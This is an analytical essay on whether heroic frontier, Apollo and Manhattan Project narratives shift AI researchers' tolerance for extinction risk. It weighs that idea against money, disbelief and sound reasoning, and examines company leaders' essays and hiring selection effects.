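# Heroic frontier narratives and researchers' tolerance for risk in AI development

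## How a story about making history could change the risks a scientist accepts

Scientists who build advanced artificial intelligence often describe the work as a historic mission, and some compare it with the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, or with Apollo, which put people on the Moon. Many of them think the work could kill everyone but continue anyway. The mission story may help explain this by changing which dangers researchers accept and which warnings they take seriously. But money, disbelief in the danger and sound reasoning could each produce the same behaviour.

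Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left in late 2025 to help the AI company Anthropic decide how its Claude models should behave. He took the job even though, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that advanced AI destroys the entire future of the human species in double digits. He also wrote that Anthropic itself might play an important part in human extinction, that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify it.

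Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, holds a view similar to Carlsmith's. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. As Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes, almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

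Anthropic is a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that train the most capable models. Several of these firms aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The term has no agreed definition, as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained in a speech covered in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*. Hubinger works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

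### The story and its setting

A heroic frontier narrative is a story in which a few exceptional people open unknown territory on behalf of humanity and must face danger to do it. Mission framing is milder and needs neither heroes nor danger. It presents a job or project as a task of historic importance rather than as ordinary research or business. For example, in its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI states that it will "consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helps others to reach safe and beneficial AGI. A firm with an ordinary commercial goal would be unlikely to count a competitor's success as its own.

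Both kinds of talk are common in big science, which is research done in large, costly, hierarchical projects, usually with state or corporate money. In a project that size, one person among thousands can feel part of something enormous while believing that their own share in the outcome is close to nothing.

The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier fits an older version of the story. By 1929 he had built a rocket car, a rocket train and a rocket plane, and he gave hundreds of talks and demonstrations to thrilled audiences. In 1930 one of his experimental engines exploded and killed him. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Valier to show that inventors are sometimes killed by their own inventions. But Valier mainly risked his own life, while an AI researcher who accepts a chance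 of human extinction accepts it for everyone else too. A volunteer deserves admiration for risking his own life, but extending that admiration to the researcher requires a further argument.

### Estimating a danger, tolerating it and imposing it

A risk estimate is how likely a person thinks a harm is, while risk tolerance is the largest chance of that harm the person will accept for a given gain. One researcher may stay at a laboratory because she thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% and would leave at 1%, while a colleague stays because he thinks it is 15% and would leave at 30%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) makes the same distinction between optimism, which concerns beliefs about the future, and risk-seeking, which concerns choices.

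People's choices alone don't show whether they see less risk or are more willing to take it. In *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (1997), Weber and Milliman therefore asked people how risky they found their options as well as which they preferred. In one experiment, commuters chose between trains with uncertain arrival times. Their preferences changed when the options offered gains in travelling time instead of losses, which would ordinarily look like a change in their appetite for risk. But their judgments of which train was riskier had also changed, and once the researchers accounted for that, most commuters had the same attitude to risk as before. A stock-picking task showed the same pattern when investors went from making money to losing it. Weber and Milliman also cite a study in which entrepreneurs saw less risk than other managers did but showed no greater liking for it.

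The experiments involved train times and small investments, which are very different from human extinction. Still, they give a reason to suspect that a mission story, if it has any effect, changes how much risk researchers perceive and not how much they are willing to accept. Weber and Milliman argue that better information could correct a mistaken estimate of risk, whereas a changed preference calls for attention to people's emotions.

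Willingness to accept a risk is different from willingness to impose it on people who did not choose it. A climber may accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying on a mountain and be horrified to expose a stranger to the same risk. The engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure across activities and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones, according to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*. A consultancy's summary is weak support for such a round number, but the evidence that voluntariness has some effect is better. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a 1978 study in which people judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Dread influenced the judgements more than it had in 1978, and whether people take on a risk voluntarily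 contributed more to that dread.

### A bookkeeping rule

A simple inequality helps to keep these claims apart. Suppose that a researcher continues when

r + b > d × L

The largest increase in the chance of catastrophe, d, that a researcher will tolerate from taking part in the work is (r + b) / L. Here r is the private reward of the work (standing, pay, the pleasure of an absorbing problem), b is the good that the researcher's taking part adds to the world, and L is the loss if catastrophe comes. The rule is a way to sort claims, not a finding. Nobody has measured these quantities, and few people do the sum in their heads. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe a similar model, in which a person's readiness to take a risk equals the perceived benefit minus the perceived risk, with the risk multiplied by a number that represents the person's attitude to risk.

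If L is 1,000, r is 1 and b is 2, the tolerated risk is 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%. Suppose the researcher comes to believe that the work will do far more good, so that b rises to 50 and nothing else changes. The tolerated risk is then 51 / 1,000, or 5.1%, even though the researcher is no more reckless and the danger is the same.

The rule does not include the overall chance of catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom). A researcher might put p(doom) at 20% but think that her joining the work raises it by a thousandth of a percentage point. If L is 1,000, d × L is 0.01, far below the 3 on the other side of the rule, so she can carry on without contradicting herself. A safety specialist who expects to lower the chance of catastrophe has a negative d, so a high p(doom) becomes a reason to take the job. Carlsmith reasons partly in this way. Much of what looks paradoxical in such people's behaviour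 comes from mistaking their p(doom) for their d.

That does not settle the matter in their favour, because the rule considers only one person at a time. If a company could replace any one of a thousand researchers within a month, each has a d near zero, yet all thousand leaving together might remove most of the danger. The result also depends heavily on the choice of L, which is easy to miss. If L is 1,000, the end of humanity counts only a thousand times as much as one person's private reward. If L is a billion, with r and b as in the first example, the tolerated risk falls to three in a billion, and only an equally large b could raise it again.

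Consent is also missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares throwing a brick from a high building at someone with throwing it without first checking whether anyone is below. A probability calculation does not obviously capture the moral difference between the two acts, and a full account has to separate risks that people choose, risks imposed on people who accept them, and risks imposed on people who do not. Carlsmith's complaint about private companies concerns the last kind, and changing the value of b or d would not answer it.

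### What each part of the story could move

Different parts of a mission story affect different terms. The table starts from r = 1, b = 2 and L = 1,000 and changes one thing at a time.

| Part of the story | Term | Illustrative change | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.3% |
| Prestige of belonging to a chosen few | r | from 1 to 10 | 1.2% |
| Promised cures and abundance | b | from 2 to 50 | 5.1% |
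| Distance from the people exposed | weight given to L | from 1,000 to 100 | 3% |
| "Someone else will do it" | d | from 1% to 0.01% | 0.3%, as before |

In the last row, the researcher's tolerance stays the same, but the estimate of their own effect drops below it. With an estimate of 1%, d × L is 10 and the researcher should stop, while with an estimate of 0.01%, d × L is 0.1.

People in the field have given examples of each of these moves. On prestige, an Anthropic employee in the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay listed pressures on their own judgement, among them a stable high-status job and the "inner ring dynamics" of being in the know. Sean Goedecke describes the largest version of the promised good in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. He says many researchers believe that humanity can survive in the long run only with the help of superintelligent AI, even though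 the same technology might end the species.

The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton has questioned whether human extinction would be so great a loss. If people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK", he said, in a remark quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. This version of the frontier story, in which the pioneers themselves disappear, directly reduces L. Most researchers would reject it. More often, people may underestimate the loss because they fail to imagine it. The If Anyone Builds It essay suggests that many executives and engineers accept the arguments about extinction in the abstract without picturing the people they know dead.

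People who believe their own choice makes no difference can bear the prospect of any loss, and even be cheerful about it. In The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, an interviewee named Liu puts the chance of doom at around 50% and says he is smiling because nothing can be done about it.

The story may still be true. AI may well cure diseases, and a researcher who learns that it will has good reason to raise b. The story is a separate cause only if it changes a term by more than its facts justify.

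### Three rival explanations

Money is the simplest rival explanation. Pay is part of r, and a large enough r will lead someone to accept almost any d without help from a story. But Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, in a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), though he gave up nothing by saying so. The Anthropic employee in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay likewise rated equity a tiny influence compared with status and friends, and another participant replied that people do not notice everything that sways them. Self-reports therefore can't settle how much money affects researchers' tolerance for risk.

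The second is honest disbelief. Someone who thinks the catastrophe will not happen has a d of practically zero and needs neither a reward nor a heroic story to do the work. This surely covers many people in AI. Karanam, of University College London, reports that when her team asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their worries, their answers differed greatly from the headlines about extinction. *The psychology of AI doom*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and calls the extinction scenarios excessive hype, arguing that attention and praise push people who voice mild worries towards stronger ones.

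Disbelief in the risks explains researchers' tolerance for them better in the field at large than at the frontier AI companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics among the 25 were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Disbelief cannot explain Carlsmith's or Hubinger's tolerance at all, unless they believe what they say only superficially.

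The remaining rival explanation is that these researchers are reasoning correctly. Perhaps the danger is real, someone will build the technology in any case, and a careful person does more good inside a leading company than outside it. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in an interview that humanity is taking far more risk than it should, but he still defended the company's attempt to race and be careful at once. Carlsmith holds that the prospect of someone else building superintelligence is the only viable justification for trying to build it. He also describes a false version of that argument, in which people will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action". The claim that people will build it anyway is about d, while the wish to be part of the action is about r.

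The explanation can differ from one company to another. Nolan reported that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that OpenAI staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic staff understood them and believed that no rival would act as responsibly.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test would give two groups the same facts about a project's dangers, benefits and pay, but describe it to one group as a historic mission and to the other as ordinary research. If the first group accepted a higher chance of harm, the difference would be due to the story. Asking both groups to estimate the risk as well, as Weber and Milliman did with the commuters, would show whether the story made the project seem less risky or made people willing to accept more risk.

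Outside the laboratory, the main difficulty is separating influence from selection. Companies that talk of missions may attract people who were already bold or hopeful, in which case the story affects who joins but not how they think about risk. Telling the two apart requires records of the same people before and after they join. Carlsmith, for example, published many of his core views on AI before he joined, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. He feels lucky to have done so because a company may act as an echo chamber and distort its employees' views.

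A researcher's stated reason can also be tested by asking what they would do if it no longer applied. Someone who works on dangerous AI only because others would do it anyway should want to stop if the others agreed to stop, and Carlsmith says he supports a coordinated halt until the science of safety is much better. A colleague who gives the same reason but would carry on regardless has some other motive. It can also help to check when a reason first appeared. Engineers now often say that China would otherwise get there first, but the If Anyone Builds It essay objects that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began. A reason someone adopts years after a decision cannot have caused it, though it may be why they continue the work now.

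Two findings would count against the idea that a story about making history changes the risks researchers accept. One would be that researchers on equally dangerous projects, with equal pay but no talk of history, accepted the same odds. The other would be that people at the frontier AI companies dropped the heroic language and went on making the same choices.

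## The frontier, Apollo and Manhattan Project stories told about AI

Scientists talked like pioneers long before anyone worked on AI. In the United States the habit goes back to the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who told historians in Chicago in 1893 that free land in the West, and settlers' steady advance into it, explained American democracy and character. That frontier had just closed; the 1890 census had found that no clear frontier line remained. By 1914 Turner was offering students at the University of Washington a replacement, the "new frontiers of unwon fields of science".

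Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran American military research during the Second World War and helped to start the atomic bomb project, used the image of the frontier to argue for public research funding. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his July 1945 report to President Truman, he pointed out that the government had once "furnished land for pioneers". Those frontiers had mostly gone, he wrote, but the frontier of science remained, and he presented it as one that, unlike Turner's West, would never close. He concluded that the government should pay for basic research and leave scientists free to choose their subjects.

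John F. Kennedy made danger part of Apollo's appeal. Speaking in Houston in September 1962, he said the city, once an outpost on the old frontier of the West, would become one on "the new frontier of science and space", and he called the voyage to the Moon "the most hazardous and dangerous and greatest adventure" in human history. The danger fell mainly on astronauts, who had volunteered, and three of them died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. People who compare AI with Apollo are therefore comparing it with a project in which nearly everyone in danger had chosen the risk.

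### What the frontier image hides

In *Reimagining the Frontier of Science*, the introduction to her book *On the Frontier of Science*, Ceccarelli (2014) treats the frontier metaphor as a filter on scientists' attention. It directs them toward the rugged, risk-taking loner who competes to be first to claim unowned territory, and away from collaboration across borders, the public, and anyone who already lives in the territory.

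Her clearest case is the biologist E. O. Wilson, who described the search for species in the Brazilian rainforest as a hunt for treasure. American scientists found this thrilling. But she told UW Today, in *new book explores frontier metaphor in science* (2014), that Brazilians, fearing foreigners would take their biological wealth and patent it, closed their borders to foreign biodiversity researchers.

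In the same interview, Ceccarelli said she was troubled by the idea that scientists have a manifest destiny "to push forward at all costs". That comes close to a claim about risk tolerance, but her evidence is speeches and audiences' reactions to them. She did not measure whether scientists who talk like pioneers accept more danger. Her point about unowned territory applies more directly to AI. Settlers who believe the land is empty see nobody to ask for permission, and researchers who picture AGI as unexplored country may likewise overlook the people who would share the danger, treating a risk they impose on others as if it were only their own.

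Ceccarelli doubts that anyone could remove the frontier metaphor from American speech. In 2001, President George W. Bush tried to reverse it by describing the land beyond the frontier as deadly when he argued for limits on stem cell research. This worked for a while, but his opponents then used the frontier myth to portray him as un-American. Ceccarelli would rather scientists use the metaphor more carefully, for instance by praising the cooperation of a wagon train.

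### The word "frontier" in AI

The term "frontier AI" spread through AI policy in 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, used it for highly capable models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones. A model overtaken by a newer one no longer meets the Forum's definition, but it can still meet the paper's because it is as dangerous as before.

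In *The harms of terminology*, Gina Helfrich (2024) argued for dropping the term "frontier AI". She objected to the colonial associations of "frontier" and to the term's emphasis on speculative future dangers over the harm that AI systems already do.

Using the word "frontier" is poor evidence that someone holds a heroic view of AI development. Ceccarelli counted eight businesses with "frontier" in their names within five miles of her home, including an insurance adjuster and a surety bond agency. Most engineers who say "frontier model" probably just mean one of the best models available. To find a heroic frontier narrative, one has to look at longer pieces of writing, where someone explains who the heroes are and what purpose the danger serves.

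### Two essays by company leaders

In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words on the future of AI. Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett (2026) compared the two closely in *The Compulsory Imaginary* and concluded that they make the same case in different styles, with Altman writing as a prophet and Amodei as a scientist.

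Barkett's framework combines three ideas from the sociology of science. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of a desirable future that science would make possible, which institutions promote in public until it seems like the natural course of events. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept to study government efforts such as South Korea's promotion of nuclear energy. The sociology of expectations examines how promises affect the present. A confident forecast attracts money and talent, which make it more likely to come true. A vanguard vision is a future projected by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to say which futures are possible.

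With these tools Barkett finds four moves in both essays.

- **Self-exemption** means disowning the role of prophet and then taking it up. Amodei writes that he dislikes company leaders who talk as if "it's their mission to single-handedly bring it about like a prophet". He goes on to predict the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- **Teleological naturalisation** makes a series of choices look like destiny. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up decades of research in three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett calls that sentence passive, which it is not, but it does leave out everyone who decided to fund and pursue the method.
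- **Qualified acknowledgement** concedes a risk and at once outweighs it. Altman admits that the story will not be entirely positive, "but the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to find a way through the risks.
- **Implicit indispensability** makes the company necessary without advertising it. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice, and neither essay discusses revenue or competitors. Yet the future that both men describe depends on the technology their companies build.

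Each of the last three moves could change a term in a researcher's calculation. The belief that AGI is coming anyway lowers d, and the belief in a tremendous upside raises b. The belief that this company in particular has to be there also raises b, because joining it would then do more good than joining another.

It is unclear whether reading the essays leads any researcher to weigh risk differently. Barkett says that close reading can show how a text works, but not whether its readers believe it, resist it or interpret it differently. Both essays were also written for the general public, not specifically for researchers. An engineer at Anthropic may have found Amodei's essay inspiring or embarrassing, or may not have finished it.

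Barkett's reading is also open to dispute. When Amodei rejects grandiosity, Barkett treats this as a way to make grand claims more credible, and it is hard to see what Amodei could have written that would count against the theory. Barkett does offer a test, which is whether a caveat narrows the claims that follow it, and judges that Amodei's opening caveats fail. But Amodei also lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. He settles on a speed-up in biology of at least tenfold, though he remains open to far more. A more sympathetic reader could say that these limits narrowed his forecast.

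Barkett argues more broadly that the companies' position pushes their leaders towards this kind of story, whatever their personalities. Two essays are thin evidence for that claim. Barkett concedes that the essays may be similar because the companies imitate one another or face the same market, and that there is no comparable company without such a story for comparison.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

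The Manhattan Project has a following inside AI companies, unlike the frontier image, which is mostly a habit of speech. In an interview for Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), the journalist Dylan Matthews recalled seeing Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* on a coffee table at Anthropic's offices. He also recalled an employee there whose laptop had a sticker of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory. The presenter said histories of the project were required reading among some researchers. Altman has noted that he shares a birthday with Oppenheimer, and he called the Manhattan Project an effort "on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to".

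A researcher could read Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* as a guide to greatness or as a warning, so admiring the book or keeping a copy on a coffee table doesn't necessarily mean admiring the bomb. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched the book for physicists' reasons for continuing work on the bomb and found them eerily similar to the reasons AI developers give now.

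President Trump made the comparison official policy in his executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He called for a historic national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", described AI as a frontier of discovery and said that America was in a race for global technology dominance. His practical instructions were more modest: he directed the Department of Energy to build a computing platform that uses federal scientific data to train AI models and run agents that test hypotheses.

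Chris Wright, the energy secretary, invoked Apollo as well as the Manhattan Project. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), he said that from "the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission" the nation's brightest minds had answered the call, and that the country was now calling on them again. The department aimed to double the productivity of American science within a decade, drawing on about 40,000 of its own scientists, engineers and technical staff. The mission's first-year portfolio came to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), some of them intended to advance the "frontiers of Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that a year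 after the launch the mission's director, Darío Gil, was rebutting reports that his office had diverted money from other research to the mission. Such budget disputes are common in big science.

Trump's order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition but does not mention the danger. It refers to risk only when it requires "risk-based" security measures to protect data and computers. The order also requires a yearly report on the platform's capabilities, users, results and partnerships, but does not list accidents or harm among the required topics.

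### Objections to the comparison

Martin and Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay from about 2019, that speakers who invoke the project borrow its authority and its promise of success. The project had advantages that AI lacks. Physicists had already worked out the principles of nuclear fission, so the remaining work was mostly engineering. The goal was precise, and after the first test explosion everyone knew they had reached it, whereas researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. A wartime government could gather the leading experts in one secret programme and spend $2 billion on it, about $30 billion in 2019 money. The project's scientists also feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

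Some of Martin and Halina's argument has not held up well. Several technology companies now each spend more than $30 billion a year, largely on data centres for AI. Martin and Halina also thought a crash programme was unlikely to succeed where nobody understood the underlying principles, but AI companies have since made rapid progress without a settled theory of intelligence. Their point about the goal holds up better. It matters for risk because people who cannot agree on what the finished product is will struggle to agree on when to stop.

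In Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that many Manhattan Project scientists thought everyone might die if they failed, while many AI researchers now pursue success even though it may hurt them. Only those who think a rival's AI would be worse than their own still have the earlier scientists' reason to fear failure.

The historian Adam Tooze objects that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is too comforting. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he notes that people talk less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki than about the Manhattan Project, and that they know the world survived the nuclear arms race. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a Chinese version of his newspaper column, he argues that the White House's use of the precedent creates urgency and drama but also some reassurance. If he is right, the story works mainly by lowering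 people's estimates of the risk, not by making them braver. However, he has no data on readers, and someone who has just read Rhodes's book may well be more frightened.

Tooze also objects that AI, unlike the Manhattan Project, is funded by private fortunes and debt. He cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. On this account, the heroic comparison obscures the most ordinary reason AI companies find it hard to stop, which is financial.

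The Manhattan Project analogy has spread widely in government. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, lists official uses, including a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and Wright's phrase "Manhattan Project 2". She argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy when the government needs time to deal with the threats. She accepts one part of the comparison, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company. But a released model does its harm later, through the many people who misuse it, rather than killing directly as a president's launch order would.

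Critics also draw different lessons from the bomb project about how much influence scientists have. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) presents it as proof that scientists have considerable influence, and so a heavy responsibility. Martin and Halina stress how little say the physicists had once the bomb existed, since the government used it on cities over the objections of many of them. These lessons are compatible if scientists have most of their influence before the technology works. In that case, AI researchers who plan to build the technology first and argue about its use afterwards would be arguing when they had less influence.

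### Four versions of the story

People who use history to argue for AI tell at least four different stories, and each gives listeners a different reason to discount warnings.

One version of the story casts a nation as the hero of a race in which the danger is coming second. In a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised, in capital letters, an American victory. In this version, anyone who urges caution is helping the other side. Critics doubt that such a race exists. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes evidence that the story misrepresents what China is trying to do with AI, and quotes the policy researcher Samm Sacks on how easily the word "China" gets things done in Washington.

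The story of AI as a voyage of discovery can be told without an enemy. Its best-known line is Oppenheimer's remark that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them", which both Marketplace and Tallarita quote. A person who believes this may see a warning as timid, or as pointless since someone will make the discovery sooner or later.

Amodei's essay is largely about curing disease. He expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. If he is right, more people die with every year of delay, and anyone who warns of a danger has to argue that it outweighs the harm of delay to patients who are already ill. This version of the story has the most substance because its promised benefits are specific enough to check. It also changes b more than any other version does.

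The fourth hero is a guardian against catastrophe, who builds the dangerous thing so that it turns out safe. Matthews said that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic entered the field because they thought the technology could be very dangerous. He had heard the suspicion that such talk is marketing, but found it far-fetched that people who had worried about AI since they were students had been pretending all along. This version is the hardest to test from outside, because warnings that would drive most people away from a project can give a guardian a reason to join it or become more committed to it.

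Most speakers mix these versions. Trump's order combines the race with discovery, and someone at Anthropic may believe in both the cure and guardian versions. The versions differ on what would justify stopping. A treaty with China would remove the reason to hurry for someone who wants to win the race, but not for someone who wants to cure disease. Someone who believes in the guardian version would want to know whether the treaty made anyone safer.

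### AI as normal technology

Martin and Halina proposed the electrical grid as a better comparison for AI than the bomb, though they admitted that the comparison lacks flair. The grid grew piece by piece, mostly in private hands at first, amid arguments about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop a similar idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will arrive at the pace at which people and institutions change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. Factories took decades to gain much from electric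 motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. If AI follows the same course, there will be no single moment of arrival, and so no small group of people who bring it about. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare to withstand many kinds of accident and misuse, and they oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few trusted hands.

Rapid progress in model capabilities does not by itself refute this view, which is mainly about how fast the rest of society can adapt. The view is weakest where adoption faces few obstacles. AI companies can use their own models for AI research without waiting for hospitals or courts to reorganise, and most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were worried about this development.

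Taking the heroism out of the story would not necessarily make researchers more cautious. A researcher who sees AI as a normal technology expects smaller benefits from it, but also a smaller catastrophe if it goes wrong. The work becomes an ordinary job with ordinary hazards, so the researcher loses the heroic role but has little reason to leave.

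## Who joins the leading AI companies: prestige, calling and money

A mission story can change how much danger an AI company accepts by changing who applies to work there. Suppose a hundred qualified engineers all think a project carries a 3% chance of disaster. Half would tolerate at most a 1% chance and half at most 10%, so their average tolerance is 5.5%. The cautious half don't apply, so the average among those who join is 10%, even though no individual's tolerance has changed.

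Selection can also lower a company's average risk estimate. Suppose instead that all hundred would tolerate a 3% risk, but half estimate the risk at 1% and half at 10%. Only those who estimate 1% join, and if the true figure is 4%, everyone the company hires has underestimated it. A newcomer may take her colleagues' agreement that the risk is small as evidence that it is, even though selection alone would have produced that agreement.

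Company researchers and academics answer surveys about risk differently, which may be partly because some worried researchers refuse to join the companies. Resignations have the same effect, since the average tolerance for risk among employees rises when the most worried one leaves.

### Companies that attract the worried

Anthropic, by contrast, at first attracted people who applied partly because they feared AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. It had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

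They presumably also believed that joining made catastrophe less likely (a negative d in the bookkeeping rule), since fear alone would not have brought them in. Equally frightened people who think another strong competitor only speeds up the race stay outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Hiring therefore selects the worried people who trust the company, and they may take warnings about AI very seriously but warnings about their own employer much less so.

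Growth dilutes the traits a company's founders selected for. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former employees told Nolan that it has struggled at times to keep its safety-conscious culture. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company had more than 500 open jobs in August 2026, including about 90 in sales and over 60 in AI research and engineering.

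Many people who worry about AI's risks still work at these companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports the views of researchers who think the industry is racing ahead while safety measures lag. These reports can't show what share of the staff is worried, because reporters on such a story look for people who are.

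### Credit for being first

Prestige also attracts people, and those who wait risk losing it to someone faster. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that science rewards originality above all, so whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the recognition. He used this to explain why scientists, who profess to care only about the truth, have fought so bitterly over who was first. According to *Merton’s sociology of science* (2009), the reward system in Merton's account drives scientific change, and its emphasis on priority also leads to fraud and plagiarism.

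Charles Darwin nearly lost credit for the theory of natural selection because he delayed publishing it. He had worked on it for about twenty years when, in June 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing the same idea. Darwin's friends presented both men's work together within two weeks, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* the next year.

Suppose a team has a result ready and is deciding whether to spend six months checking that it is safe to release. If a single rival has a 2% chance of getting there in any given month, the team has an 11% chance of losing the credit by waiting. With five such rivals the chance is 45%, about four times as high, although the checks are just as useful.

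Merton also studied how often several people make the same discovery independently. Where this is common, a team that waits may lose everything it was working for, while the world loses little because another team will soon publish. Frequent independent discovery also supports the replaceability argument, the claim that abstaining changes nothing because someone else would do the same work.

Competition for credit can encourage recklessness, but it can also speed up the search for dangers, because the first person to demonstrate a serious flaw in a model can become famous for it. Haste is also harmless when the discovery itself is harmless, as it was when Darwin rushed to publish his theory of natural selection.

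A decade later, Merton (1968) found the same motives in James Watson's memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure. In *Behavior patterns of scientists*, he pointed to the race for priority, the champion rival to defeat, the pursuit of data from sometimes reluctant collaborators, and the open ambition for a Nobel Prize.

Direct evidence that AI researchers compete for credit in this way is hard to find, but some job moves are consistent with it. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, reported that leading researchers were leaving DeepMind when its models no longer topped leaderboards and it was releasing them more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers who want a part in a historic first have a reason to leave a laboratory that is falling behind. But these researchers may have left for more money or because they preferred colleagues elsewhere, and others at Google have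 resigned over safety.

AI companies also do not fully fit Merton's scheme. They keep many of their methods secret, and the company gets more credit for a new model than any one scientist does. Researchers may care more about being present for a discovery than about being credited with it.

### What zookeepers accept and what they demand

Some people join because they have a calling, meaning work they feel meant to do, whatever it pays. In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) studied how a calling affects American zookeepers, who earn little and have few chances of promotion. They formed hypotheses from interviews with keepers (23 at one Midwestern zoo, according to Knowt's *Study Notes on Neoclassical Calling and Zookeeping*), then tested them with a survey of keepers at 157 zoos.

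Zookeepers with a stronger sense of calling found more meaning in their work and were more willing to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort for it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to hold their zoo to a higher standard.

In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson called the link between a stronger calling and a lower salary alarming. He suggested that managers may pay people with a calling less because they know these employees won't quit. The survey cannot establish that, because low pay may instead drive out people who lack a calling, or people who earn little may console themselves by finding meaning in the job. In one survey of people who look after laboratory animals, however, those with a calling tended to earn more.

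Bunderson and Thompson asked zookeepers what would make them quit, and few could think of anything, according to Entrepreneur's *Staffers Might Love Their Jobs... And Never Tell You*. The keepers felt that nobody else would care for the animals if they did not. A safety researcher will stay at an AI company for the same reason if she thinks it would be worse without her. The replaceability argument rests on the opposite belief but also keeps people in their jobs, because an engineer who thinks his company would be exactly the same without him sees no point in leaving.

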